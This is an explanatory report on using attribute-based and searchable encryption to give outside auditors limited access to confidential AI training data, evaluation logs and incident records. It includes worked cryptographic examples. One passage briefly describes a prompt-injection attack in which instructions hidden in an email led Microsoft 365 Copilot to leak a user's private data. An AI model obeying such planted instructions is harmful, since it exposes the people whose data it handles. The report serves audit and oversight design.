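# Attribute-based and searchable encryption for outside access to confidential AI training data and logs

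## What records are at stake, and from whom are they to be hidden?

Attribute-based encryption (ABE) locks data so that a key opens a record only if a stated rule allows it. The rule, called an access policy, is a logical formula over labels, or attributes, such as "incident record", "July 2026" or "accredited auditor". Searchable encryption lets the computer storing encrypted data pick out the records that match a query without decrypting them. Much of the research on both methods concerns rented storage, where a hospital or company keeps its files on another firm's machines. It wants to prevent that firm from reading the files while letting its own staff find and open the ones they have a right to see.

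AI developers are in much the same position, except that some of the people who want to read their files are outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent auditors should verify developers' safety and security claims, and that this requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". Deep access is hard to secure because an auditor who can read more can also leak more. Encryption that controls who can read which records, while still allowing searches, is one conceivable way to make access both deeper and more secure.

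### Three stores of records

A training corpus is the text, images and other data from which a model learns. Developers treat its composition as a trade secret. It may also contain copyrighted works and personal data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that it may contain dangerous technical material too, such as biological weapons designs. An auditor might ask whether the corpus includes a given publisher's articles.

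The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and soon afterwards requested documents showing "to what extent and in what form" its content exists in the training datasets. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search those datasets efficiently. It instead offered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could inspect the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The court ordered this arrangement, and the publishers say that using it took dozens of emails and calls and numerous cross-country trips. They now allege that OpenAI could search its data all along. This is one side's account, and parts of the testimony are redacted, but it gives a fair picture of what inspecting a training corpus now involves.

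Evaluation logs contain the prompts, outputs and scores from tests of a model. If the model worked as an agent, using tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task, the logs also contain a transcript of its steps. The prompts are confidential because a developer who knows them can prepare a model for the test. The outputs may include working attack code or legally protected details of nuclear technology. An auditor could ask which runs of a cyberattack test took place before a model's release, and whether the published score left any out. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of moderate depth to catch this kind of cherry-picking.

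Logs of ordinary use resemble evaluation logs but hold far more personal data. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations and later 20 million. OpenAI fought the second demand as an invasion of its users' privacy, lost, and then gave access to a de-identified set under controls meant to limit copying and printing. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from the period before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers contend that they had to accept the 20 million as a sample because OpenAI said it could not search its logs for their content. If so, the lack of a usable search made the disclosure broader than it needed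 to be. Most people whose conversations are in such a sample have nothing to do with the dispute.

Incident records describe events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Ezell and colleagues write that, to explain an incident, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The most useful items are often the most sensitive, such as the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and browser history. Public incident databases usually lack these items because contributions are voluntary.

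In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers hid instructions in an email and so extracted a user's private information. An investigator would want to know which text entered the agent's context before it released the data, and where that text came from. A record of this may also describe an unfixed weakness, and it may contain health, legal or financial details about people who never dealt with the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that showing such a record to an auditor can itself breach the regulations that the audit is supposed to demonstrate compliance with.

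### What auditors ask for

Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of information, in six categories, to which a developer might grant access. Only some are records that a developer could encrypt and store. The last two columns below separate these from the other entries.

| Category | Entries | Could sit in an encrypted store | Could not, or need not |
|---|---|---|---|
| System access | 7 | None in a useful form: weights are a file, but an auditor needs to run them | Querying a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals |
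| System information | 8 | Evaluation results and logs, system logs, compute records, technical documentation | Live monitoring tools |
| Governance and process | 11 | Board minutes, internal incident reports, approval emails, earlier compliance reviews | Interviews and casual conversations |
| Operational and contextual | 4 | Emails and messages about safety-relevant events | Attending meetings, walkthroughs, inquiries with outside parties |
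| External feedback | 2 | User complaints, letters from researchers and regulators | None |
| Public information | 5 | None | System cards, regulatory filings, published research |

By this rough count, 17 of the 37 entries are stored records that need protection, including evaluation logs and incident reports. Training data appears only as summaries. Brundage and colleagues include the data itself in their definition of "white-box" access, the most complete kind, which they say is typically reserved for audits at the higher levels of assurance. A searchable training corpus would therefore go beyond what most auditors can expect to see soon, while searchable logs would fit requests they already make.

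Auditors employed by the developer face a similar choice. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide the information such auditors might use into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, control designs), operational (incident records, interviews) and technical (logs, model evaluations, code). They find that technical information provides better assurance but carries a greater security risk.

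### Who takes part, and what each may learn

A system of this kind has four roles. The data owner, here usually the AI developer, is the party the records belong to. The host is the outside provider that stores the encrypted records and runs searches on them. The querier is anyone who wants records or answers, such as an employee, an auditor or a regulator. The attribute authority, a role specific to ABE, creates the keys. In the shared database described in *Data Querying with Ciphertext Policy Attribute Based Encryption* (Almarwani, Konev and Lisitsa, 2022), it creates a public key for everyone and a master key that it keeps secret. It then uses the master key to make a personal key for each user, based on that user's attributes.

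Whoever holds the master key can make a key to any record. If the developer owns the data and also holds the master key, auditors can read only what the company they are auditing lets them read. If another party holds it, the developer has to trust that party with every record.

What must be hidden differs for each party that might see the records. The host should read none of them. At present this depends largely on a promise. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), providers do not open customers' data without permission unless they must to keep their machines running or the law compels them. If the customer encrypts the data and keeps the keys elsewhere, a host under a court order can hand over only ciphertext, the scrambled output of encryption.

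The querier, by contrast, is supposed to read some of the data. ABE can confine an auditor to certain records, but it cannot control what the auditor does with a record after decrypting it. For that, Brundage and colleagues suggest older safeguards, such as monitored laptops, work on the company's premises and nondisclosure agreements. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026), which concerns live checks on what an agent is about to do, has the stricter aim of hiding data from the auditing service itself. The service computes on encrypted inputs and returns an encrypted verdict. ABE cannot meet that standard, because it is designed to let somebody read the record.

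Confidential records could also reach rival firms. Several developers may use the same auditor, and what the auditor learns at one company may inform its work at another. The host can also be a competitor, since some large cloud providers build AI models. The public needs the auditor's conclusions more than the records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish summaries or redacted reports and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

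Auditors also have information to hide. A developer that can see which tests an auditor runs can work out what to fix or conceal, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company cannot observe. The same concern applies to an auditor's search terms in a searchable store.

Cryptographers distinguish between "honest-but-curious" and malicious hosts. An honest-but-curious host follows the protocol, storing what it receives and running each search correctly, but studies everything that passes through its machines. A malicious host may also break the protocol. Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange*, plan for distributors that alter the software records they store, or give outdated copies to some customers and current ones to others. Encryption alone protects records from a curious host, but it does not reveal that a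 file has gone missing. This matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud storage, because the host's paying customer may be the company under investigation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes the option that data owners keep their own logs and submit them on request, and it warns that merely storing such data creates a risk of leaks. Storage adds little cost, at least for usage data, where the same work estimates the overhead at about 0.01% or less of the cost of running the model. A good reason to use an outside host instead is that investigators without inside access often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation to reach lasting evidence, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes. A copy with a third party would reduce that dependence, provided that the investigator can also obtain a key.

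### How encryption works, in brief

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key, in effect a long random number, to scramble and unscramble a record. It is fast and suits large amounts of data. But everyone who reads the record needs the same key, and a single leak of that key exposes every record encrypted with it.

Public-key encryption gives each person a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the matching private key, which its holder never shares, can decrypt. A developer can therefore encrypt a file for an auditor without the two of them ever having agreed on a secret. However, public-key methods are much slower, so practical systems combine the two in what cryptographers call hybrid encryption:

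1. The developer's software draws a fresh random symmetric key, *k*, for the record.
2. It encrypts the record with *k*.
3. It encrypts *k*, which is only 16 or 32 bytes long, with the auditor's public key.
4. It sends both ciphertexts to the host and keeps *k* out of the host's reach.

The auditor downloads both parts, recovers *k* with the private key and uses *k* to decrypt the record. The slow method handles only a few bytes, leaving the rest to the fast one.

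With ten readers, step 3 produces ten encrypted copies of *k*. Cloudflare, which runs a network of data centres for other companies' websites, had this problem on a large scale. Its customers wanted their websites' secret keys to be readable only in certain places, such as the European Union. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) explains that encrypting each key separately for every authorised data centre multiplies the storage by the number of centres. A new centre can't read any keys until somebody encrypts them again for it. Cloudflare turned to ABE, which replaces the many copies with one, encrypted under a policy that any machine with the right attributes can satisfy. The overhead then grows with the number of attributes instead of the number of users, according to *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption* (Hu, 2023), a report for the US standards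 agency NIST.

For audits, saving storage matters less than no longer needing a particular person's public key in step 3. A developer can therefore encrypt today's logs for anyone who later holds the attribute "accredited auditor", even before anyone has appointed an investigator.

### Present status of the idea

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI developer, auditing organisation or public agency using ABE for training data, evaluation logs or incident records, and no published proposal to do so. A company could be using such a system privately. On the public evidence, the idea rests on an analogy with research on databases and cloud storage.

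Its components are used elsewhere. Cloudflare's ABE system, Portunus, runs across more than 400 data centres and handles millions of requests per second, although Ladd and colleagues note that few of the many academic proposals for ABE have led to large deployments. Databases have been slower to adopt ABE. Almarwani and colleagues found in 2022 that no database engine supported ciphertext-policy ABE, in which each record carries its own access policy, so they had to add the encryption in the application.

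The most similar system is Petra, a prototype that Abu Ishgair and colleagues built for software bills of materials, which list a piece of software's components. Regulations increasingly require these lists, and vendors want to hide parts of them. Petra encrypts the sensitive parts with ciphertext-policy ABE and lets customers search the unencrypted parts and any encrypted parts their keys can decrypt. Abu Ishgair and colleagues expect that a government agency or an auditor might check the lists for tampering. Storage grew by 13%, and encryption and decryption each added less than a second for a list of average size. These figures are encouraging for incident reports, which are also short and have regular fields. They are weak evidence about a training corpus, which is vastly larger and mostly free text.

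Within AI, *TRUST* (2026) comes close to the same idea. It proposes splitting an AI system's reasoning trace into pieces and encrypting each piece under its own symmetric key. Each auditor receives the keys to their assigned pieces and, for context, to the pieces immediately before them. No auditor can reconstruct the whole trace. But the keys go to auditors already assigned to particular pieces, so the scheme does not provide for a reader whose identity is unknown at the time of encryption.

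Other proposals for confidential AI audits mostly take a different approach. *Attestable Audits* (2025) and *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) use trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that run known code on data the machine's operator cannot read, and give the auditor results instead of records. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a privacy software group, tested its framework on such secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only with small systems outside production. Abu Ishgair and colleagues considered this hardware for Petra but preferred ABE because ABE needs no live service to pass the data on. An encrypted file includes its access policy, and a regulator with a valid key could open a copy years later, even if the original machine no longer existed.

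## How does attribute-based encryption decide who can read a record?

An ordinary file server runs a program that checks each person's credentials before handing over a file. Anyone who breaks into the server can bypass the program and take everything. ABE enforces the access policy through decryption instead. The encrypted record and the reader's key contain numbers that combine to unlock the record if the attributes satisfy the policy and otherwise give a useless result. The host can therefore send the same ciphertext to everyone who asks, including people with no right to read it.

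### Opening a record by overlap

Attribute-based encryption grew out of research on iris scans. In identity-based encryption, a sender encrypts a message to a name or email address, and an authority gives the owner of that name the matching private key. In *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption*, Sahai and Waters (2005) wanted to use a person's iris scan as the name. Because two scans of the same eye differ slightly, they treated each scan as a set of features and let a key open a message if at least *d* features matched.

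The features can also be non-biological, a use that Sahai and Waters called attribute-based encryption. In their example, the head of a computer science department encrypts a document to the labels "hiring-committee", "faculty" and "systems", and anyone whose key has all three can read it.

If the authority gave each person a separate private key for every label they hold, people could pool their keys. An auditor with a key for "incident record" and a colleague with a key for "July 2026" could together open a July incident record that neither has permission to read. The authority could instead make one key for each combination of labels that should open a record, but the number of keys grows exponentially with *d*.

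Sahai and Waters needed key parts that work together only if they belong to the same person. This property is called collusion resistance, and it means that people who pool their keys can open only what at least one of them could already open alone. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters call it the defining property of ABE in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*. Some earlier attempts to control access with public-key encryption lacked it, and two colluding users could defeat them, according to Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters in *Attribute-Based Encryption with Non-Monotonic Access Structures*.

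### Splitting a secret

The solution uses secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979. In Shamir's version, a dealer picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret number, then gives out its values at other points as shares. If the polynomial is a straight line, any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, a line with that value at zero passes through the share.

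The arithmetic is modular, so every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. In this example, the prime is 11, the secret is 7, and the policy is "incident AND July 2026". A reader must have both shares, so the authority uses a line. For user A, it draws the line 7 + 3X at random. The share for "incident" is the value at X = 1, which is 10. The share for "July 2026" is the value at X = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. On any line, twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2 gives the value at 0. User A's shares therefore give 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

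User B has the same policy but gets a new line, 7 + 5X. B's shares are 1 and 6, and 2·1 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. Combining A's first share with B's second gives 2·10 − 6 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11 instead of 7, because the two shares lie on different lines.

A and B could each already open the record, so they had no reason to pool their shares. Suppose instead that A's policy is "incident AND June 2026" and B's is "evaluation log AND July 2026", with the same two lines. A record labelled "incident" and "July 2026" matches half of each policy. Only A's first share and B's second apply to it, and together they give 3. With a prime as small as 11, two random lines would coincide one time in eleven. Bethencourt and colleagues used a prime about 160 bits long, which makes a chance match practically impossible.

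In this toy version, A can read the numbers 10 and 2, work out that the secret is 7, and tell everyone. Because all keys share the same secret, anyone could then open every record in the system. Real schemes therefore keep the shares in exponents, where their holders can use them but cannot read them.

### Pairings

The authority hides a number *a* in an exponent by publishing or handing out g^a, where g is a fixed element of a mathematical group. Repeatedly multiplying by g runs through the whole group and returns to the start after *p* steps, so exponents follow the arithmetic modulo *p* used above. Computing g^a from *a* is fast, but recovering *a* from g^a should be infeasible if the group is well chosen and *p* is large.

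Some calculations are still possible on the hidden numbers. Anyone with g^a and g^b can multiply them to get g^(a+b), or square g^a to get g^(2a). But nobody should be able to compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b, and ABE needs to multiply two hidden numbers, one from the reader's key and one from the record.

A pairing makes this possible. It is a function *e* that takes two elements of the group and returns an element of a second group, with the property

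e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

The pairing multiplies the two exponents even though neither is visible. The element e(g, g) must not be 1, or every result would be the same. The result is in the second group and cannot be paired again, so a scheme can do only one such multiplication. In practice, the first group consists of points on an elliptic curve.

### The 2006 scheme, step by step

Sahai and Waters fixed *d*, the required number of matching attributes, when they set up the system, but this rule can't specify which attributes must match. With *d* = 2, a key for "incident", "July 2026" and "high severity" opens a July incident record, but it also opens a high-severity evaluation log from July. In *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (2006), Goyal, Pandey and colleagues replaced the count with a formula in each key. In this scheme, called key-policy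 ABE, records carry attributes and each key carries the policy. Key-policy ABE has four steps.

1. **Setup.** The attribute authority picks a secret random number tᵢ for every attribute *i*, and one more secret number *y*. It publishes Tᵢ = g^(tᵢ) for each attribute, together with Y = e(g, g)^y. The secret numbers form the master key.
2. **Encryption.** The data owner picks a fresh random number *s* for the record and hides the message M by multiplying it by a mask: E′ = M·Y^s. For each attribute on the record, the owner adds Eᵢ = Tᵢ^s = g^(s·tᵢ). The list of attributes goes alongside, unencrypted.
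3. **Key generation.** The authority splits *y* into shares according to the querier's policy, using new random polynomials for each key. If attribute *i* has the share *c*, the key contains D = g^(c/tᵢ), where the division is also modulo *p*.
4. **Decryption.** The querier pairs each part of the key with the part of the record that has the same attribute:

   e(D, Eᵢ) = e(g^(c/tᵢ), g^(s·tᵢ)) = e(g, g)^(s·c).

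The secret tᵢ cancels, leaving the share multiplied by *s*. For an AND of two attributes, the querier squares the first result and divides by the second. In the exponent, this takes twice the first share minus the second, as before, and gives e(g, g)^(s·y) = Y^s. The querier then divides E′ by Y^s to recover M.

If the record lacks an attribute that the policy requires, it has no Eᵢ to cancel the tᵢ in that part of the key, so the reader cannot recover that share. In practice, M is the short symmetric key used in hybrid encryption, and the reader uses it to decrypt the record.

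To illustrate the whole scheme using the example with 11, let the authority's secret numbers be 2 for "incident" and 3 for "July 2026", and let *s* be 4. Every entry below is an exponent modulo 11, which nobody could see in a real system.

| | "Incident" | "July 2026" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the record, s·tᵢ | 8 | 1 |
| A's share | 10 | 2 |
| A's key part, c/tᵢ | 5 | 8 |
| Pairing A's part with the record | 7 | 8 |
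| B's share | 1 | 6 |
| B's key part, c/tᵢ | 6 | 2 |
| Pairing B's part with the record | 4 | 2 |

The exponent of the mask is s·y = 4·7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. User A computes 2·7 − 8 = 6, and user B computes 2·4 − 2 = 6, so both can remove the mask. If they combine A's first result with B's second, they get 2·7 − 2 = 12, or 1 modulo 11, and M stays hidden. A learns the mask for this record but does not learn *y*. The next record has a different *s*, so its mask is different.

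### Larger policies

Goyal and colleagues write a policy as a tree. Each leaf is an attribute, and each branching point is a gate that requires at least *k* of its *n* branches. An AND gate requires all of them and an OR gate requires one. The authority splits the secret *y* from the top of the tree down. At each gate, it draws a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 and gives each branch one of the polynomial's values as a share. If a branch leads to another gate, its share becomes the secret to split at that gate.

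For "incident AND (July 2026 OR August 2026)", the authority draws a line and gives one share to "incident" and the other to the OR gate. The OR gate needs only one branch, so its polynomial is a constant and both months receive the same share. The reader can therefore decrypt an incident record from either month.

Date ranges take more work because ABE can only test whether a label is present. Bethencourt and colleagues solve this by writing a number in binary and making each digit a label. The number 9, or 1001, becomes four labels, one for each position. A policy can then test whether a number is less than 11 with a few AND and OR gates that compare digits from the left. A comparison with an *n*-digit binary number needs at most *n* gates. Bethencourt and colleagues put the digits in people's keys, to record a hiring date, for example, but the same method works on records. A log entry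 could carry its time as 32 binary digits, and a key could cover any interval.

The 2006 scheme could not efficiently express NOT. Ostrovsky and colleagues give the example of a biology professor on a university review panel, who should be able to read the comments on every department except his own. An auditor with a conflict of interest would need a similar restriction. Labeling each record with every department it does not concern ("not biology", "not history" and so on) would make the records enormous, and the labels would not cover departments created after encryption.

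To let a key forbid a label, the scheme uses a polynomial that takes one more point to determine than the record has labels. Each label on the record supplies one point, and the forbidden label in the key supplies another. If the record also has the forbidden label, two of these points are the same, so the reader has one too few to determine the polynomial.

Allowing NOT in a policy makes labelling errors more dangerous. With only AND and OR, leaving a label off a record can only keep readers out. But if the policy is "incident AND NOT legally privileged", leaving "legally privileged" off an incident record lets the reader in. A developer who wants a missing label to block access could instead attach "cleared for release" to records that pass review and have the policy require that label.

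Processing time is unlikely to be an obstacle for a moderate number of records. In the 2006 scheme, encryption takes roughly one exponentiation per label, and decryption takes one pairing for each label the reader uses. A pairing took about 5.5 milliseconds on the desktop computer that Bethencourt and colleagues used. At that speed, the pairings needed to decrypt a million records under a two-label policy would take about three hours, and modern machines are much faster.

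The basic scheme needs a published number for every possible attribute, but Goyal and colleagues also give a version in which any string of text can serve as an attribute. The authority then has to fix only the maximum number of attributes per record, so a developer could start labelling logs with the name of a new model on the day it appears.

### What the security proofs cover

Cryptographers define the security of ABE through a game between an attacker and a challenger. In the version that Goyal and colleagues use, the attacker names a set of attributes to attack and then receives the public numbers. The attacker may request keys for any number of policies that the chosen attributes don't satisfy, and then submits two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one at random, encrypts it under the chosen attributes and returns the ciphertext. The attacker may request more keys under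 the same restriction before guessing which message it contains. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than random guessing.

This definition includes collusion resistance, since an attacker with a thousand keys is equivalent to a thousand people pooling theirs. In the game, the attacker has to name the target before seeing the public numbers, but a real attacker can choose after seeing them. The game also doesn't cover hiding the attributes, readers who pass on what they decrypt, or theft of the master key.

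Goyal and colleagues prove that anyone who wins the game could also tell e(g, g)^(abc) from a random element when given g^a, g^b and g^c, which cryptographers believe is hard. Bethencourt and colleagues give a weaker kind of proof, which they list as a limitation. It covers only attackers who treat the group as a black box and ignore how the computer represents its elements. Cheung and Newport (2007), in *Provably Secure Ciphertext Policy ABE*, base their proof on the same hard problem as Goyal and colleagues, but their basic scheme allows only policies that join attributes, or their negations, with AND.

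All these security proofs assume that the underlying problem is hard to solve. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, which conceals the origin of cryptocurrency payments, is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers, according to Abrams (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*. Tornado Cash uses proofs built on pairings. If the weakness is in its elliptic curve, any ABE system on the same curve is also exposed, but a flaw in the proof method alone would not affect ABE. The risk is greater for stored records than for short-lived messages, because a host that keeps old ciphertexts can read them once somebody breaks the curve, even if the developer has since moved to a better one.

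Programming errors are a more ordinary danger. Chaliasos and Pham's *AI meets Cryptography 1* (2026) describes seven flaws that their firm's AI tools found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One of them, a one-line mistake in how the code made shares for AND gates, completely broke the access control of CIRCL's ABE. It was the only one of the seven that Cloudflare rated critical, and Cloudflare has fixed it. The mistake was in the step that the example with 11 illustrates, which suggests that an auditor relying on ABE should have that part of the code checked with special care.

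### A key to one slice of an audit log

Goyal and colleagues had audits in mind from the start. They define an audit log as a detailed account of all activity on a computer system or network, and such a log is a prized target for attackers. Ordinary encryption protects it from outsiders, but a forensic analyst who needs a few entries must either get the secret key, which unlocks all of them, or rely on someone who already has the key to decrypt the relevant entries and pass them on.

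With key-policy ABE, the logging software labels each entry with the user's name, the date and time, and the type of data involved. An analyst gets a key for one investigation. For example, the key might open any entry in which the user is Bob, and any entry from four days in October 2005 that concerns naval operations near North Korea. Analysts who pool their keys still can't read an entry that none of them could read alone.

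Goyal and colleagues also describe a version for the US Army's computer emergency team, which would label each network connection with seven unencrypted attributes, such as its source and destination address, and encrypt its contents. They admit that the analysts must be able to see the attributes of every entry, which could be a problem in highly secret environments. As a partial remedy, they suggest a second layer of encryption with a key shared by all the analysts, which would hide the attributes from everyone else. They leave open how to hide attributes from the analysts themselves, and note that a solution would also allow keyword search on encrypted data.

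An AI developer could apply the design to agent logs with few changes. Its software would label each entry with the model's name, the date, the tools the agent used and whether a monitor raised an alarm. Encryption depends only on these properties, so the software would not need a list of auditors. Years later, someone investigating one incident could receive a key for "model P AND browser AND (3 July 2026 OR 4 July 2026)".

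The version with free-text labels also lets key holders make narrower keys from their own. A lead investigator with a key for all July incidents could give an outside specialist a key for only those that involved a browser, without going back to the authority. Even without delegation, the developer can't be sure who has access, because an investigator can always copy a key or share decrypted records. Delegation at least gives investigators a way to share less.

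### Attributes on records or on readers

Ciphertext-policy ABE instead puts the attributes in the keys and the policy in the record. Bethencourt and colleagues give the example of a senior FBI agent who encrypts a memo about a bribery case. Only staff of the public corruption offices in Knoxville or San Francisco, managers above a certain level, and one named consultant can read it. The agent knows what kinds of people should see the memo but may not know who all of them are.

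The shares move from the key to the record. The data owner picks a random number *s*, splits it according to the policy and puts the shares in the ciphertext. The mask is e(g, g)^(αs), where α is a secret of the authority. Another of the authority's secrets, β, links the record to the key. The record contains g^(βs), and each person's key contains g^((α+r)/β), where *r* is a random number chosen for that key. Pairing the two gives

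e(g^(βs), g^((α+r)/β)) = e(g, g)^(αs) · e(g, g)^(rs).

This is the mask multiplied by an unwanted factor, e(g, g)^(rs). The key's other parts, one for each attribute, contain the same *r*. If the attributes satisfy the policy, the reader can combine those parts with the shares in the record to compute the factor and divide it out. An agent from the San Francisco terrorism office and a friend from the New York corruption office have the right attributes between them, but they can't pool their keys, because each key contains a different *r* and the parts of one can't remove the factor left by the other.

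For audits, the two forms differ in what the developer must decide when it encrypts a record. Suppose a developer encrypts an agent's transcript in July 2026. Under ciphertext-policy ABE, the developer must state who may read the transcript, for example "safety team OR accredited auditor". This policy also covers auditors accredited later. But if a new law in 2027 gives investigative powers to an agency that the policy does not mention, the agency cannot read the transcript. To give it access, either the developer must encrypt the transcript again or the authority must give the agency's staff an attribute meant for someone else.

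Scope is also a problem, because a key with the attribute "accredited auditor" opens every record whose policy that attribute satisfies, including those unrelated to the auditor's task. The developer could write record labels into the policy, so that the July transcript requires "auditor AND July 2026 AND incident". Someone assigned to July incidents and August evaluations would then need the labels for both months and both record types, and a single key with all four would also open August incidents. The authority could issue two separate keys, which even one person holding both could not combine. But this effectively imitates key-policy ABE and returns the choice of scope to the authority.

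Key-policy ABE lets the developer label records now and leave the investigation to be defined later. This suits regulators, who seldom know in advance what they will want to ask. However, a key can select records only by the labels they already have. If nobody labelled records by the tools an agent used, an investigator looking into those tools needs a broader key, which opens more records than the inquiry requires.

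The drawback of key-policy ABE is that the developer gives up control. Bethencourt and colleagues stress that the person encrypting "exerts no control over who has access", except through the choice of labels, and must trust whoever issues the keys. That party could issue a key that covers every incident the company has ever recorded. Ciphertext-policy ABE leaves an honest authority less discretion because it only certifies facts about people, though a dishonest authority can still certify a false one. Dividing the role among several authorities reduces this danger, and expiry dates in keys or policies can limit how long a mistake lasts.

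Key-policy ABE is better for incident records and evaluation logs that outsiders may investigate, provided that the developer and regulator can agree on who issues the keys. Ciphertext-policy ABE is better for documents with a known audience, such as a finished audit report for the board and one regulator. Petra and Portunus use it, perhaps because software vendors and Cloudflare's customers can say in advance which kinds of reader they will accept.

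A developer might want both protections, so that only an accredited auditor whose investigation covers a record can open it. The developer could split the record's symmetric key into two halves and encrypt one half under each form, but that would bring back the problem Sahai and Waters set out to solve. An accredited auditor with no assignment could recover one half, an assigned investigator who had lost accreditation could recover the other, and together they could read the record.

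## How can a host find records it cannot read?

ABE determines who may decrypt a record, but it doesn't help anyone find the records they need. In the 2006 scheme, the labels are stored unencrypted beside each record, so a host can select everything marked "incident record" and "July 2026". It can't select the incidents in which an agent contacted a particular company, because the company's name is encrypted. To find them, an auditor would need a key to every July incident and would have to download and decrypt them all. The developer could add the company's name as a label, but then the host could read it.

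Searchable encryption hides the search terms too. The developer's software picks out the terms someone may later search for, scrambles each one and stores the results with the encrypted record. To search for a term, a person needs its search token, a secret value that works only for that term (some papers call it a trapdoor or a capability). Anyone with the token can test it against the scrambled terms and learn which records match.

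A crude method scrambles a given word the same way every time, so the host can search by looking for identical strings. According to *How to Search on Encrypted Data*, an introduction to the subject, the industry calls this "tokenization" and it is not really secure. The host can count how often each string occurs and guess the common words. Better methods make the same word look different in every record until someone uses the search token for it.

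### The 2004 audit log

*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes such a method for investigators. The system recorded queries sent to a database. If Alice Smith asked for all Ford cars, the software encrypted her query and extracted keywords from it, such as "user: Alice Smith", "keyword: ford" and the time. The prefixes separate queries she made from queries that only mention her name.

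In this system, an escrow agent holds a master secret and plays much the same role as the attribute authority in ABE. An investigator who wants to see Alice Smith's queries asks the agent for a token for "user: Alice Smith". If the agent agrees, the investigator uses the token to find and decrypt the matching log entries and no others.

If the escrow agent instead did the searching and handed over the results, its machine, the most sensitive in the system, would have to process the whole log while connected to it. Waters and colleagues expected requests for tokens to be infrequent, so the escrow agent's machine could be kept well away from attackers. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for AI agent logs, with one entry for each step an AI agent takes and keywords such as "model: P" and "tool: browser". Choosing the escrow agent raises the same problem as choosing who holds ABE's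 master key.

### A version with shared secrets

Waters and colleagues describe two versions of their scheme. The simpler one uses a keyed function, which turns a secret key and an input into a string of bits, written H(key, input). The same key and input always give the same string, but the string looks random to anyone without the key.

The scheme also uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing a message with a random-looking string, called a mask, hides the message, and XORing the result with the same mask restores it.

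The escrow agent gives each logging server a secret S. To write an entry, the server takes these steps:

1. It draws a random record key K and encrypts the entry with it.
2. It draws a random value *r*, which it stores unencrypted with the entry.
3. For each keyword *w*, it computes a = H(S, w) and then the mask b = H(a, r).
4. It joins K to a flag, a fixed string that everyone knows, and computes c = b XOR (flag, K).
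5. It writes the encrypted entry, *r* and all the *c* values to the log.

The token for a keyword is a = H(S, w). For each entry, the investigator combines the token with that entry's *r* to get the mask *b*, then applies the mask to every *c* in the entry. If a result begins with the flag, the entry has the keyword, and the rest of that result is K.

In a toy example, the flag is 000 and K is 1011, so the server hides 0001011 twice, once for each keyword. The investigator has only the token for "tool: browser", which gives the mask 1100110.

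| Keyword on the entry | Server's mask *b* | Stored value *c* | Investigator's result | Begins with 000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tool: browser" | 1100110 | 1101101 | 0001011 | Yes, so K is 1011 |
| "model: P" | 0111010 | 0110001 | 1010111 | No |

The investigator doesn't learn what the other keyword is. A three-bit flag would let a wrong keyword pass the test one time in eight, so real flags are longer. A false match does little harm, because the supposed record key almost certainly fails to decrypt the entry.

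The random value *r* prevents the host from linking entries that share a keyword. Without it, "tool: browser" would have the same mask in every entry. If the host XORed the stored values from two browser entries, the mask and both copies of the flag would cancel, leaving a row of zeros at the start of the result. The host would then know that the entries share a keyword.

### Removing the secret from the server

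In this version, the server needs S to write entries, but anyone who has S can also make a token for any keyword. An intruder who steals S can therefore search and read everything the server has logged under it.

Regularly replacing S limits the damage to entries written since the last change, but the escrow agent then needs a live connection to the servers, which exposes it to attack. Tokens also grow, because the agent must include a part for every secret that any server has used. With 50 servers and daily changes, a token covering one year would have 18,250 parts. Worse, an intruder might learn enough to impersonate the server and receive its future secrets, and could then read the server's new entries even after the company has repaired it.

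The second version removes the secret from the server. It uses identity-based encryption, with keywords in place of people's names. The server encrypts the flag and K to the identity "tool: browser", and the token is the private key for that identity.

Their method is based on the pairings described earlier. The escrow agent picks a secret number *u* and publishes g^u. A public hash function turns each keyword into an element Q of the group. For each entry, the server draws a random number *r*, computes

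e(Q, g^u)^r = e(Q, g)^(ur),

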